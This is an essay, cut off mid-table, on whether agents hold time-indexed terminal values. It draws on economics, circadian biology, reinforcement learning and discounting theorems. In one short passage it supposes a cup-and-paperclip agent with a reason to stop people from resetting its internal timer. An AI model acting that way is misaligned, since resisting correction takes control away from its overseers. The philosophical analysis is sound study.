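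Past consumption can also make enjoyment more expensive. Stigler and Becker suggest that a heroin user gets less euphoria from a given dose the more he has taken before, so he may take more and more of the drug while wanting euphoria just as much as he always did. A change in prices can also change what people do without changing what they like. A lawyer whose hourly pay doubles may stop cooking, even if she likes home-made food as much as ever, because an evening in the kitchen now costs her twice as much in lost earnings.

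A common objection is that explanations like these can fit anything. Nobody has a direct measure of skill at listening to music, so if someone listens more over time, we can say her skill has grown, and if she listens less, we can say she has used up what was new in it. Stigler and Becker made a similar complaint about their opponents, since an economist who can attribute any failed prediction to a change in tastes can also explain anything. The objection applies to both sides unless they say in advance which changes would count against their explanations.

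The objection is much weaker if we can measure or alter the circumstance separately from the choice it is supposed to explain. Robinson and Berridge gave their rats injections to make them lack salt before testing whether they approached the lever, so they didn't have to infer the lack of salt from the approach. For the agent in our table, we could measure its blood sugar before breakfast. We can't do much of this for a lifelong change in someone's taste in music.

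The approach handles some preferences better than others. The forum post *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* starts with preferences that depend on facts, such as wanting to believe something if there are strong arguments for it. Someone with this preference will change her beliefs when she hears new arguments, but the preference stays the same. The person who gets bored with apples also fits Stigler and Becker's approach well, because the apples already eaten make the next one less enjoyable. The person who simply prefers oranges at weekends is harder to explain this way. We could suppose that something about weekends makes oranges more enjoyable, but unless we can say what it is, we are only restating the preference.

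One commenter on the post suggests that a standing wish to follow one's own whims is very common, and hasn't seen anyone model it well. Modelling it would be difficult because the wish is compatible with any behaviour, so knowing that a person has it doesn't help predict what they will eat on Saturday.

### Honesty in the morning and at night

So far the things that varied with the hour were meals, rooms and prices. If people were more honest at some hours than at others, that would challenge the idea of fixed values more, because many people claim to value honesty for its own sake.

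In four experiments, Kouchaki and Smith (2014, *The morning morality effect*) found that people lied and cheated less in the morning than in the afternoon. They attribute this to a decline in self-control and moral awareness over the day. Gunia, Barnes and Sah (2014, *The Morality of Larks and Owls*) objected that an estimated 40% of people have more energy later in the day. If dishonesty depends on tiredness, these "owls" shouldn't be most honest in the morning, as "larks" are.

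Gunia and colleagues ran two experiments, with almost 200 people in total according to the BBC's *Early risers 'less moral at night'*. As the NZ Herald describes them, the researchers held the first in the morning and paid people for every number puzzle they said they had solved. The researchers checked the answers afterwards and found that owls were more likely to have cheated than larks. In the second, people rolled a die either between 7:00 and 8:30 or between midnight and 1:30. They earned more for reporting higher numbers, so a group whose average was well above 3.5 had probably lied, as the writer Aaron Earls explains. The science writer Wray Herbert, in *Virtuous Rhythms*, reports that larks cheated more at night than in the morning, while owls tended to cheat more in the morning.

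If this is right, people's honesty depends on whether they are at a good or bad point in their own day, not on the hour itself. How much a person values honesty and money could then stay the same all day, even if she finds the money harder to resist when she is tired. Her cheating at midnight would be poor evidence about her terminal values, since people who lack self-control often do things they don't value.

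However, the finding is not very secure. Ingram, Ay and colleagues (2016), in *Molecular insights into chronotype and time-of-day effects on decision-making*, used a questionnaire about habits to sort students into 30 larks and 42 owls, then repeated the puzzle task with some in the morning and others in the late afternoon or evening. The effect of time of day on cheating didn't differ significantly between larks and owls (p = 0.35, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 35% of the time).

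They also estimated the timing of some students' body clocks by measuring the activity of two genes in hair follicles, sampled three times at eight-hour intervals. This gave them just 16 larks and 8 owls. In this smaller sample, the effect of the time of day did differ between the groups (p = 0.04). The larks cheated three times as much in the evening as in the morning. The owls cheated more in the morning, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

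Ingram and colleagues take this as support for Gunia and colleagues' conclusion. But they also gave the students a game that measures risk-taking, and found no sign that the effect of the hour on risk-taking depended on a student's type, whichever way they sorted the students. In all, they tested for such a dependence four times and found it once. If there were no real effects and the four tests were independent, at least one would be significant about 19% of the time. The result also shows how the objection to Stigler and Becker can arise in practice, since "being at a bad point in one's day" predicted cheating on one definition but not on another, and a defender of fixed values can always choose the definition that works.

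### Is a body clock a circumstance?

Hunger in our model depends only on when the agent last ate, but real hunger depends on more than that. People have usually gone longest without food when they wake up, yet most aren't hungriest then, and many skip breakfast.

Scheer, Morris and Shea (2013), in *The Internal Circadian Clock Increases Hunger and Appetite in the Evening*, investigated whether the cause is the body clock, the system in the brain and other organs that keeps a rhythm of about 24 hours even without daylight. On an ordinary day we can't separate its effects from those of meals and sleep, because all three follow the same timetable.

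Twelve healthy adults therefore spent 13 days in a laboratory, where they lived through twelve "days" of 20 hours each. The body clock can't adapt to such a short day, so it continued on its own rhythm. Each breakfast came about four hours earlier by the body clock than the last, and over the twelve cycles every meal and every sleep fell at all points of the clock's rhythm. The researchers kept the light very dim so that it wouldn't reset anyone's clock, and worked out the clock's timing from body temperature. The participants rated their hunger five times in each waking period, always at the same intervals after waking, which gave 60 ratings per person. (The researchers left one participant out because he or she had used the rating scale incorrectly.)

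Hunger was lowest at about 7:50 on the body clock and highest at about 19:50. The difference was 17% of the average rating (p = 0.004), and it didn't depend on how long the participants had been awake, or therefore on how long ago they had eaten. Appetite for sweet, salty and starchy food followed a similar rhythm, but appetite for vegetables did not.

We could include this in our model by letting h depend on the body clock as well as on the last meal. If h averages 4 before a meal and varies by 17% between its morning low and evening high, it ranges from 3.66 to 4.34. The same meal after the same fast then gains about 13 in the morning and 17 in the evening, by the formula 6h − 9.

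This is awkward for anyone who says that circumstances explain everything, because the circumstance that has changed is the reading on a clock. There are two ways to respond.

One reply is that the body clock is part of the agent's context, just like its stomach. It is a physical process, and things other than the date can alter it. *The metabolic significance of peripheral tissue clocks*, a review of research on body clocks, reports evidence from both humans and mice that earlier mealtimes influence when hunger comes. The people in Scheer and colleagues' experiment reported being hungrier, and the clock was one of the causes. They did not report a desire to eat at 19:50 as such.

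The other response is that the agent has a built-in time index. The state of a body clock mainly indicates what time it is, whereas the state of a stomach indicates how much a person has eaten. If what an agent finds rewarding depends on its internal clock, then it depends on the time, whatever we call the clock. The clock may even be inseparable from the parts of the brain that produce wants. *Circadian regulation of hedonic appetite in mice by clocks in dopaminergic neurons* presents evidence that the daily rhythm in mice's appetite for tasty food comes from clocks inside the dopamine neurons of a brain region involved in reward.

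One way to choose between these responses is to shift the body clock and see whether the preference shifts with it. Scheer and colleagues' experiment couldn't do this, because the participants' body clocks stayed roughly in step with the real time of day throughout. Mulder and colleagues describe one that did, in which an insect-eating weaver bird had learned to visit different places at different hours. When the experimenters shifted the lighting schedule six hours earlier, the bird's visits moved earlier too, but by less than six hours, as we would expect if it was following a body clock that was still adjusting.

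The evidence on human hunger is less clear. *Short-term changes in human metabolism following a 5-h delay* reports an experiment that moved people's light, sleep and meals five hours later. If their body clocks hadn't caught up, their hunger at each point after waking should have changed, but the researchers found no significant difference. They suggest this may be because their design and analysis differed from those of earlier studies, most of which point to some daily rhythm in hunger.

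Even if a preference follows the body clock, a defender of the built-in index can reply that the index is in body time. It may help to ask whether the agent cares if its clock is right. Suppose the agent that makes cups and later paperclips relies on an internal timer to know the date. It has a reason to stop anyone from resetting the timer, because with the wrong date it would make cups when it wants paperclips. A traveller who flies from London to New York has no such reason to protect her body clock. She is usually glad when it adjusts, even though she will then get hungry five hours later by London time. The cup-maker's terminal value is about the date, and it uses the timer to track that date. The traveller's clock affects when she is hungry, but she doesn't want to be hungry at any particular hour, so it makes more sense to count her clock as part of the context.

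## The case that the two descriptions are equivalent

We can classify a traveller's body clock as part of their values or as part of their context, and some people conclude that the choice is only a matter of labelling. If an agent wants different things at different hours, we can also describe it as always wanting the same thing in a world that contains a clock. The mathematics behind this claim is short and correct, but how much it proves depends on which two descriptions we are comparing.

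### Moving the hour into the state

Let uₜ(s) be the value that an agent gives to being in momentary state s at hour t. There is one such function for each hour, so an agent with a timetable has a whole family of them. Extending the numbers used earlier for work and bed, suppose they are:

| Hour | Eating | Working | In bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 10:00 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 23:00 | 3 | 6 | 8 |

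Each row is one function of the state. We can now define a single function with two inputs:

u(s, t) = uₜ(s)

We find u(in bed, 23:00) by looking in the row for 23:00 and the column for bed, which gives 8. We recover the bottom row by holding t at 23:00 and letting s vary. Neither step loses anything, so the family and the single function are both the same nine numbers in the table. Someone who reads the table row by row will say that the agent wants different things at different hours, while someone who reads it as a whole will say that its values are fixed and only the hour changes. They will predict the same choice in every situation, so no experiment could favour one description over the other.

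We can also write everything that has happened so far into the state, which turns any utility function on histories into a utility function on states. Abel and colleagues, whose theorem covered only rewards on momentary states, note that if rewards can depend on history, we have to ask whether the state should change too.

But the rewriting works only if t is the time of the outcome. "One function per hour" could also mean that at 10:00 the agent uses the 10:00 row to judge every outcome, including where it will be at 23:00. At 10:00 this agent would rather be working at 23:00 (6) than in bed (4), so it might sign up for a night shift that it will refuse to work when the time comes. An agent with the single function u(s, t) already assigns 8 to being in bed at 23:00, so it doesn't sign up. The first agent has changing values and the second has time-indexed values, but we couldn't tell them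 apart on a day when neither planned ahead.

It also matters whether "a clock in the state" means the true hour or the position of the hands. If utility depends on the hands, then at 10:00 the agent can turn them to 23:00 and go to bed, which is worth 8 instead of the 6 it would get for working. Turning the hands gains it nothing if utility depends on the true hour, so only that version is equivalent to the timetable.

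The rewriting doesn't involve hunger or tiredness. The agent that wants to keep h² + s² low goes to bed at 8:00 after a sleepless night, but the table assigns 9 to eating at 8:00 and only 4 to going to bed, so the agent's values aren't the table's values in another notation. We have shown that two ways of writing dated values are equivalent, but not that dated values are equivalent to undated values plus a changing body, which is what people usually disagree about.

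### Agents that can see the time

People who train artificial agents have to decide whether to let them observe the time. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) studied tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, T. They describe such a task as a stack of T ordinary tasks, one for each step, in which every action moves the agent to the next task in the stack. An agent that can't see the time doesn't know which task in the stack it is in.

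Their simplest example has two places, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and it gets a reward of −1 for every further step there. Suppose T = 5. An agent that jumps at the first step gets 1 − 4 = −3, and one that jumps at the last step gets 1. If the agent can see how many steps remain, it can learn to stay four times and then jump. If it can't, it has to follow the same rule at every step, and the best it can do is stay in A and get 0.

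The rewards in this example don't depend on time. Jumping always gives a reward of 1 and being stuck in B always gives -1 per step, so the time remaining is part of the agent's context, as it was for the woman selling her bicycle. But Pardo and colleagues also allow rewards to change with time, and they handle that case in the same way, by showing the agent the time. If we know only that an agent does better when it can see a clock, we can't tell whether the time affects what it wants or only what its actions lead to.

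In another of their tasks, a driver is stuck behind a queue of cars, nine places from an exit. Waiting has a 50% chance of moving the car forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% chance of a crash, which ends the attempt. When the driver has one place to go, it should overtake if only one step is left, but it can wait if there are twenty, because it will almost certainly get through. The agent that could see the remaining time learned to adjust its risks in this way, while the others learned a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking for each position.

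Pardo and colleagues also compared the two kinds of agent on 19 standard control tasks with simulated bodies and machines. Showing the agent the remaining time made learning significantly better and more stable, especially when the agent gave later rewards full weight. A one-legged hopping robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. Agents without this information still often did fairly well. Pardo and colleagues suggest this is partly because other observations, such as how far the robot has travelled, can reveal the time. A state can therefore include information about time even if nobody meant it to.

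### Values and parameters

The same rewriting came up in the forum thread *Is your time-discounting function a value, or a value parameter?*, about a post by Phil Goetz. Goetz asks how we can distinguish our utility function from the "parameters we use to apply it". His example is the rate at which people discount the future, but the hour of the day would also work as an example. One commenter interprets him as describing a function f(p, U), where U is the state of the universe, f is a person's values and p is the parameter. The commenter asks why we shouldn't just work with F(U) = f(p, U), and how uncertainty about p would differ from uncertainty about the utility function.

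Goetz replies that his post was asking this very question, and that people have long assumed it makes sense to talk about one utility function with different parameters. The assumption's long history hardly justifies it. But he also suggests that a parameter may be something that logic can constrain regardless of our values. For example, nobody can defend the belief that 1 + 1 = 3 by calling it one of their values.

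We have a similar reason to keep the agent's estimate of the time separate from its utility function. An agent that believes it is 23:00 when it is really 20:00 has made a mistake that a better clock would correct, but a better clock would not change how highly the agent values being in bed at 20:00. If we combine the estimate and the values into one function, the agent will choose the same actions, but we can no longer tell which of its choices were mistakes.

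Goetz also doubts that we can separate terminal values from instrumental ones. He calls the distinction "bankrupt", because we didn't develop our values by starting with a set of terminal ones and then adding the means of achieving them. He compares this to language, which we don't learn by starting with a few fundamental words and defining the rest. If he is right, it makes no sense to ask whether an agent values sleeping at 23:00 for its own sake. Another commenter objects that people plainly want warmth, sweetness and the absence of pain for their own sake, and want money and qualifications as means. The commenter adds that the distinction matters when an agent is about to improve itself.

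Goetz's argument is about where values come from, but the distinction is about what they depend on now. A woman might begin going to bed at 23:00 because of an early job and still do so in retirement. The origin of the habit doesn't tell us whether she now wants it for its own sake. It would help to know whether she would keep that bedtime if she learned that midnight suited her health and plans equally well.

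Another test comes from a participant in the thread, who guesses that something is a parameter if they can be happier acting against it than following it. On this test, 23:00 is a parameter for anyone who would be happier going to bed at midnight, but the test assumes that people want happiness above everything else. A second participant suggests that what young babies want is terminal, and that what varies between cultures is probably instrumental. This would make sleep terminal and a bedtime of 23:00 instrumental, which seems right for most people. But babies don't care about dates, so this test would give the wrong answer for someone who has come to care about celebrating on 14 March for its own sake.

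### When every behaviour fits

Allowing anything in a utility function creates a much more serious problem, because every agent then maximises some utility function. For any agent, we can define a function that gives a history utility 1 if every action in it is the one the agent would take at that point, and 0 otherwise. No history scores more than 1, and the agent scores 1 by doing what it was going to do anyway, so it maximises this function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay responding to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, gives the example of a creature that only twitches on the ground.

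A version of this holds for rewards too. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that for any policy, in any environment, some reward function makes the policy optimal. The reward is 0 for any action the policy might take in the current state, and −1 for any other action. An agent that follows the policy collects 0, and no agent can collect more.

This makes the original dispute empty. Consider the woman who wants a party on 14 March for its own sake. She can act on the date only if she has evidence of it, such as a calendar on the wall. We can therefore give utility 1 to histories in which she does exactly what she would do given the marks on the calendar, and 0 to the rest. This function fits all of her behaviour and refers only to those marks, not to the date. We could do the same for any other agent, and we could also write dates into a function for an agent that only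 wants to be warm. So no agent *must* have time-indexed terminal values, but we would have reached the same conclusion however the agents behaved.

We learn a little more from how an agent ranks all of its possible policies than from which one it follows. In a small environment with four policies, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* considers twelve strict rankings and finds that reward functions can represent only six. But a utility function on whole histories can usually avoid this limit, because we can assign any number to each history. We have to restrict the functions we consider if we want to learn anything about the agent with the timetable.

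### Choosing the simplest description

One restriction is to accept the simplest function that fits. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) applies this idea to reward machines, which are diagrams made of nodes. The current node records what has happened so far and determines which events earn a reward next. The paper notes that inferring a reward machine from behaviour is ill-posed, because several machines could make the same behaviour optimal. It calls two machines equivalent if the same rule for choosing actions from the sequence of states so far is optimal under both. Among equivalent machines, the minimal one has the fewest nodes.

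For a single ordinary day, the timetable is the simplest description of our agent. It has three entries, whereas an explanation by hunger and tiredness needs a formula and rules for how h and s change. Over a year of late nights, missed lunches and a week of flu, the timetable needs a new exception each time, but the formula stays the same. The birthday is simpler to describe with a date, "14 March", because a function that avoids dates has to list every calendar, phone and friend from which the woman might learn what day it is.

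We can therefore use simplicity to distinguish "values the hour" from "responds to context", as long as we have seen the agent in varied conditions. But the result depends partly on which facts we treat as basic. If "it is 23:00" is a basic fact that a reward machine can refer to, the machine needs only one node to reward sleep at 23:00. Otherwise, it has to count the hours, which takes 24 nodes. An agent's real values also may not be simple, and a person's might be quite messy.

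### Changing the clock

Another restriction is to accept only descriptions that correctly predict how the agent will act if we change its circumstances. The forum post *What information can be derived about utility functions from behavior?* describes agents who consider market rates of return when they trade gains at one time against losses at another. One hypothesis is that their utility functions discount the future at a rate that happens to match the market's. Another is that they want as much as possible in the end, and use the market rate to work out what an early gain will grow into. Both hypotheses predict the same behavior while the rate stays the same. If the rate doubles, only the second predicts that the agents will change how they trade early gains against later ones.

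We can treat the hour in the same way. Here are three agents that all go to bed at 23:00 on an ordinary day, and what we should expect from each of them:

| Why it goes to bed | Someone secretly sets its clock three hours fast | It flies from London to New York | It lives in constant light without a clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| It values being in bed at 23:00 local time | In bed at 20:00, and sorry when it finds out | In bed at 23:00 from the first night | Guesses the time, and would pay for a watch |
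| Its body clock makes it tired | In bed at 23:00 as usual | Tired at about 18:00, then later each evening | Sleeps when tired, and has no use for a watch |
| It stays up for phone calls, and believes that nobody rings after 23:00 | In bed at 20:00, and sorry when it finds out | In bed at 23:00 from the first night | Guesses the time, and would pay for a watch |

These changes separate the tired agent from the other two. (An agent that valued 23:00 by London time would go to bed at 18:00 in New York every evening, without the gradual drift.) But they don't separate the agent that values the hour from the one that uses it as evidence about phone calls. To do that, we have to change what the hour is evidence of. If each agent's friends announce that they will now ring until 1:00, the agent that wants phone calls will stay up, while the agent that values the hour will go to bed as before.

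Experiments on animals have made only some of these changes, partly because a bird can't use a watch. The results with warblers in constant light and the weaver bird under shifted lighting don't show whether the birds cared about the hour.

The test can also mislead us if an agent lacks information. Pardo and colleagues point out that if the time limit never varies, an agent does just as well knowing how many steps have passed as knowing how many remain. Suppose we train one agent of each kind on the two places A and B with T = 5, then extend the limit to 10 without further training. The agent that counts steps passed jumps at step 5 and ends with 1 − 5 = −4. The agent that sees the steps remaining waits until step 10 and gets 1. Both learned from the same rewards, so the early jump doesn't show that the first agent values "jumping at step 5". We should therefore give an agent a chance to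 learn about the new conditions before we draw conclusions about its values.

With that precaution, this is the most useful of the restrictions, because it makes each description yield a prediction that could be false. This works only if we write the description down before the experiment, since afterward we can always construct another function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent did.

### Differences that justify a preference

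In 1991, the philosopher John Broome gave the example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are circular, which decision theory normally forbids. Maurice could reply that staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering, because only the second is cowardly. If these count as separate outcomes, there are four outcomes instead of three, and his preferences are no longer circular.

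Anyone could defend any circular preferences this way, so the rule against them would forbid nothing. To prevent this, Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that justifies preferring one to the other. Maurice can keep his four outcomes if cowardice is a good reason to prefer one kind of staying at home to the other, but he is irrational if it isn't.

Our agent prefers work to bed at 10:00 and bed to work at 23:00. These preferences conflict unless bed at 10:00 and bed at 23:00 are different outcomes. Under Broome's rule, we can distinguish them if the agent is tired at 23:00 or a colleague is waiting for it at 10:00. We can distinguish them by the hour alone only if the hour itself can justify a preference. Many people would accept that the time itself can justify a preference about when to celebrate a birthday or an anniversary, but not about when to go to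 bed.

The rule therefore separates the two cases, but it is a judgement about which preferences are reasonable and doesn't show what an agent wants. Suppose somebody wants to be in bed at 23:00 for its own sake, however fresh she feels. The rule classifies her as irrational, but she still wants the same thing. Followers of David Hume, who hold that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable, would add that only the agent can say which differences matter to it. On their view, having this unusual value doesn't make her irrational.

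### How an agent divides its day

In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz argues that for humans the list of states already contains some of the agent's values, so it isn't the neutral description we have assumed so far. She imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household but is now an atheist and no longer believes that the religious rules matter. When Masha makes plans, she still separates the Sabbath from the rest of the week, counts days from sunset instead of midnight, and asks herself whether to have meat or dairy for lunch. She might have chosen a different meal if she had asked herself whether she wanted something spicy.

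People deciding what to do tomorrow aren't given a list of options, so they have to divide up the possibilities themselves. Aronowitz cites evidence that different people do this in different ways. In an experiment by Gerwien and von Stutterheim, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when a moving person changed direction, which matches how the two languages use verbs of motion.

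One could reply that such divisions merely reflect a person's values. Aronowitz accepts this for an artificial agent whose designer first decides that it should escape from hedge mazes and then picks the map that best helps it do so, because the goal explains everything about the map. But Masha's present goals can't explain why she asks about meat and dairy, since those goals conflict with dividing her options that way. Aronowitz concludes that the division is itself part of what Masha values, so Masha is ambivalent. Masha could resolve the ambivalence by changing how she divides her options or by changing her explicit values to match the division.

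The argument shows that something other than Masha's present goals shaped her divisions, but it is less clear that it was a value. French speakers presumably don't care more than Germans about changes of direction. Aronowitz also says she found no studies testing whether people's past values survive in the way they divide up their options. One could test this by asking Masha to plan her meals with other questions for a month. If she felt no loss, her old question would look more like a habit than a value.

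If Aronowitz is right, moving the clock into the state can make a difference to an agent even when the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. A person who plans in terms of "before sunset" and "after sunset" already makes decisions about time, even if her explicit values never mention it, while someone who plans only in terms of "hungry" and "full" doesn't take time into account. But Aronowitz restricts her claim to agents with limited computing ability, since an ideal agent could value an option the same way however it divided the possibilities. Her argument therefore can't show that every goal-directed agent needs values that refer to time.

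## Which time preferences an agent can hold consistently

Of the two agents that could sign up for a night shift, only the one with a single, dated utility function could make a plan and keep to it. Economists have studied this difference since the 1950s, mostly in preferences that depend on delay.

### Three discount functions

A discount function D gives the weight D(n) to an outcome that is n days away. In the standard model, the agent multiplies the value of each outcome by its weight and adds up the results. Three forms are common:

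- **Exponential:** D(n) = δⁿ, where δ is between 0 and 1. Each extra day of delay multiplies the weight by the same δ.
- **Hyperbolic:** D(n) = 1/(1 + κn), where κ is positive. An extra day matters less if the outcome is already far off. With κ = 1, a delay from today to tomorrow halves the weight, but a delay from day 10 to day 11 lowers it only from 1/11 to 1/12.
- **Quasi-hyperbolic:** D(0) = 1 and D(n) = βδⁿ for every later day, where β is also between 0 and 1. The weight drops once for anything that isn't immediate, and then falls exponentially.

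The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the exponential form in 1937. He didn't claim that reason required it. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, quote his remark about the "arbitrariness of these assumptions", and say that he chose the form because it was easy to work with. In 1955 Robert Strotz showed that it has a special property, which we will derive below. David Laibson popularised the quasi-hyperbolic form in 1997 as a simple way to represent people who are impatient mainly about the present. (Why an agent would discount at all is a separate matter.)

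### How a preference reverses

Suppose we offer an agent a choice between 100 today and 150 tomorrow, and a second choice between 100 in ten days and 150 in eleven days. The table shows what each reward is worth to three agents when we make the offer.

| Discount function | 100 today or 150 tomorrow | 100 in 10 days or 150 in 11 days |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1 | 100 against 75: sooner | 9.1 against 12.5: later |
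| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.6, δ = 0.99 | 100 against 89.1: sooner | 54.3 against 80.6: later |
| Exponential, δ = 0.6 | 100 against 90: sooner | 0.60 against 0.54: sooner |

The exponential agent is extremely impatient, but equally so at every distance. It always values the larger reward at 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the smaller one. If δ were 0.7, the ratio would be 1.05 and the agent would choose the larger reward both times.

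The hyperbolic agent's two answers don't contradict each other, since they concern different pairs of rewards. But if it still uses the same function ten days later, when the 100 is available at once and the 150 is a day away, it takes the 100 although it had planned to wait. With n days to go until the smaller reward, it compares 100/(1 + n) with 150/(2 + n), which are equal when n = 1. So it plans to wait for the 150 while the smaller reward is two or more days away, is indifferent the day before, and takes the 100 on the day.

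### Three conditions

The phrase "if it still uses the same function" matters a great deal here. We can see why from three questions for an agent. Let x and y be rewards, t an evaluation time, s and r dates no earlier than t, and k a number of days.

- A: at time t, do you prefer x on date s or y on date r?
- B: at time t, do you prefer x on date s + k or y on date r + k?
- C: at time t + k, do you prefer x on date s + k or y on date r + k?

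An agent's preferences are **stationary** if its answers to A and B always match, whatever the rewards, dates and number of days. They are **time-consistent** if its answers to B and C always match, and **time-invariant** if its answers to A and C always match.

Halevy proves that any two of these conditions imply the third. If A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, and the same reasoning works for the other pairs.

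The hyperbolic agent uses the same function of delay every day, so it is time-invariant. Because it is time-invariant but not stationary, it can't be time-consistent. But an agent that isn't stationary doesn't necessarily change its plans.

An agent might value a free minute on Saturday twice as much as one on any other day. On Thursday, we ask whether it would rather have 100 free minutes today or 80 tomorrow, and it chooses today (a value of 100 against 80). We also ask whether it would rather have 100 minutes on Friday or 80 on Saturday, and it chooses Saturday (100 against 160). On Friday, we offer that second choice again, now as 100 minutes today or 80 tomorrow, and it still chooses Saturday. Its second and third answers match, so it keeps to its plans. Its first answer differs from both, so its preferences are neither stationary nor time-invariant.

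If this agent wants free time on Saturdays for its own sake, it has a time-indexed terminal value. This causes no difficulty in planning, because the value it places on a free Saturday never changes.

The wine drinker in Schwarz's *Time consistency and stationarity* also keeps to his plans without being stationary, though for a different reason. He wants wine today, between two days without it, but not in ten days, when he will have had some the day before. His preferences aren't time-invariant either, because he now wants wine on the current day, but on day 10 he won't.

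Schwarz concludes that time invariance is a stronger assumption than it seems, because it ignores what happens on the surrounding days. The drinker wants variety on both occasions. Halevy says he places no separability restrictions on preferences, but Schwarz replies that comparing single dated rewards already assumes that the surrounding days don't matter. Schwarz seems right, at least if we want to apply the conditions to people's everyday choices.

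To fix this, Schwarz compares whole histories, including the past. Time invariance then works like the earlier test of shifting every event by the same amount. The wine drinker passes, and the agent that counts Saturdays double still fails.

### Which weights never lead to a change of plan

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, identify every way of weighting dates that is time-consistent. They consider an agent that receives a reward at each step and wants the largest weighted total. Its weights can change with its age in any way at all, which makes room for people who become less short-sighted as they get older. Let w(k, t) be the weight that the agent gives on day k to a reward on day t. Lattimore and Hutter prove that its best plan never changes, in any environment, exactly when there is a positive number αₖ for each day k such that

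w(k, t) = αₖ × w(1, t) for every day t from k onwards.

In other words, its later weights on the remaining dates must be a rescaling of its earlier ones.

Rescaling is enough. If we multiply all the weights by 3, every plan's total triples, and the best plan is still the best.

If the ratio between an agent's weights for two days changes over time, the agent will change its plan in some choices between rewards on those days. Suppose it gives days 5 and 6 the weights 0.4 and 0.2 when it plans on day 1, but 0.9 and 0.6 when day 5 arrives, so that the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. If it can have either 10 on day 5 or 17 on day 6, on day 1 it prefers the 10 (4 against 3.4), but on day 5 it prefers the 17 (10.2 against 9). The same reversal happens whenever the later reward is between 1.5 and 2 times the earlier one, and any other change in the ratio produces a similar range.

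The theorem doesn't restrict the weights an agent gives to dates on the first day. An agent can count Saturdays double, ignore February, or care more about each year than the one before, and it will be consistent as long as each date keeps its weight. An agent that gives every date the same weight is consistent too. So a consistent agent can have terminal values that refer to dates, but it doesn't need them.

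Consistency becomes much more restrictive if we also require time invariance, so that the weights depend only on delay. Today, the agent's weights for the next three days are D(1), D(2) and D(3). Tomorrow, its weights for those same days will be D(0), D(1) and D(2). By the theorem, one list must be a multiple of the other, so there is a number γ for which

D(1) = γD(0), D(2) = γD(1), D(3) = γD(2), and so on.

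It follows that D(n) = γⁿD(0), which is exponential discounting, or no discounting if γ = 1. This is Strotz's result. Exponential discounting is the only consistent kind for an agent whose weights depend on delay alone, a condition people sometimes leave out.

Lattimore and Hutter show that another agent of that type can end up with nothing. The agent can collect a single reward on any day it likes, and the reward is 1/2 on day 1, 2/3 on day 2, 3/4 on day 3, and so on. It cares equally about today and tomorrow, and not at all about anything later. On day 1 it prefers tomorrow's 2/3 to today's 1/2, so it waits. On day 2 it prefers 3/4 to 2/3, so it waits again. The next day's reward is always larger, so the agent waits forever.

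Now suppose it cares equally about every day up to day 10, and not at all about later days. It waits until day 10 and collects 10/11. This second agent can carry out its plan because its values contain a date, rather than only a delay like the first agent's. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), a paper on how agents should plan a series of actions, also uses a fixed lifetime, because a horizon that moves with the agent leads to changes of plan.

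Chess programs that look a fixed number of moves ahead also have a moving horizon. Lattimore and Hutter note that this rarely does them serious harm, presumably because few games reward endless waiting. They also prove that an agent whose preferences are only slightly inconsistent loses little. Judged by its first-day preferences, the agent loses at most the sum of the differences between the weights it uses from one day to the next, so rounding errors in an exponential discount function are harmless.

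A group must also choose whether to attach its weights to dates or to delays. Suppose two people discount exponentially, one with δ = 0.5 and the other with δ = 0.9, and the group averages their weights, giving 1 for today, 0.7 for tomorrow and 0.53 for the day after. The group prefers 140 in two days to 100 tomorrow (74.2 against 70). If it recalculates its weights from delays the next day, it will prefer the 100 (100 against 98). Millner and Heal, in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, point out that a group without a dictator can be consistent if it gives up time invariance. Here, the group could keep 0.7 and 0.53 attached to their original dates. The drawback is that the patient member gradually comes to determine the group's choices, because by day 10 the impatient member's weight has shrunk to 0.001 and the patient member's only to 0.35.

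### Why exponential discounting doesn't change an agent's values

An exponential discounter can seem to change its values every day. With a daily discount factor of δ = 0.6, a dinner worth 100 on the day is worth 0.6 ten days ahead and 7.8 five days ahead. People in forum discussions sometimes object that any discounter therefore gives different values to the same dinner on the same date, depending on when it evaluates it.

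But over those five days, the agent's value for every future outcome rises by the same factor, about 12.9. Its preferences stay the same, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change the preferences it represents, just as converting a price list from pounds to pence doesn't change which items cost more. A hyperbolic discounter's values don't all rise by the same factor. As a day passes, its weight for an outcome ten days away rises from 1/11 to 1/10, a factor of 1.10, while its weight for an outcome one day away doubles.

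We can therefore describe an exponential discounter without mentioning delay, by giving an outcome on day t a fixed weight of 0.6ᵗ. The agent's preferences are the same whichever day we call day 0, so no date is special to it, although it still cares whether good things come sooner or later.

### What people do when asked twice

To find out which conditions people satisfy, we have to ask them questions A, B and C. Most experiments ask only A and B, on a single occasion. Halevy asked all three in economics tutorials at the University of British Columbia, which students had to attend every week anyway, so waiting for a payment didn't require an extra trip.

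Each student filled in lists of choices between $100 and an amount from $99 to $110 a week later. The line at which she switched to the later payment showed how much extra money she required to wait. In week 0, the students chose between payments in weeks 0 and 1 (question A) and between payments in weeks 4 and 5 (question B). In week 4, they chose between payments in weeks 4 and 5 again (question C), without seeing their earlier answers. A coin toss decided whether the answers to B or C would count. The students also filled in similar lists for $10, and a few students in each tutorial received payments from the $100 lists.

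Halevy analysed the answers of 117 students. For the $100 lists, they divide as follows:

| Switching points | Conditions satisfied | Students |
|---|---|---|
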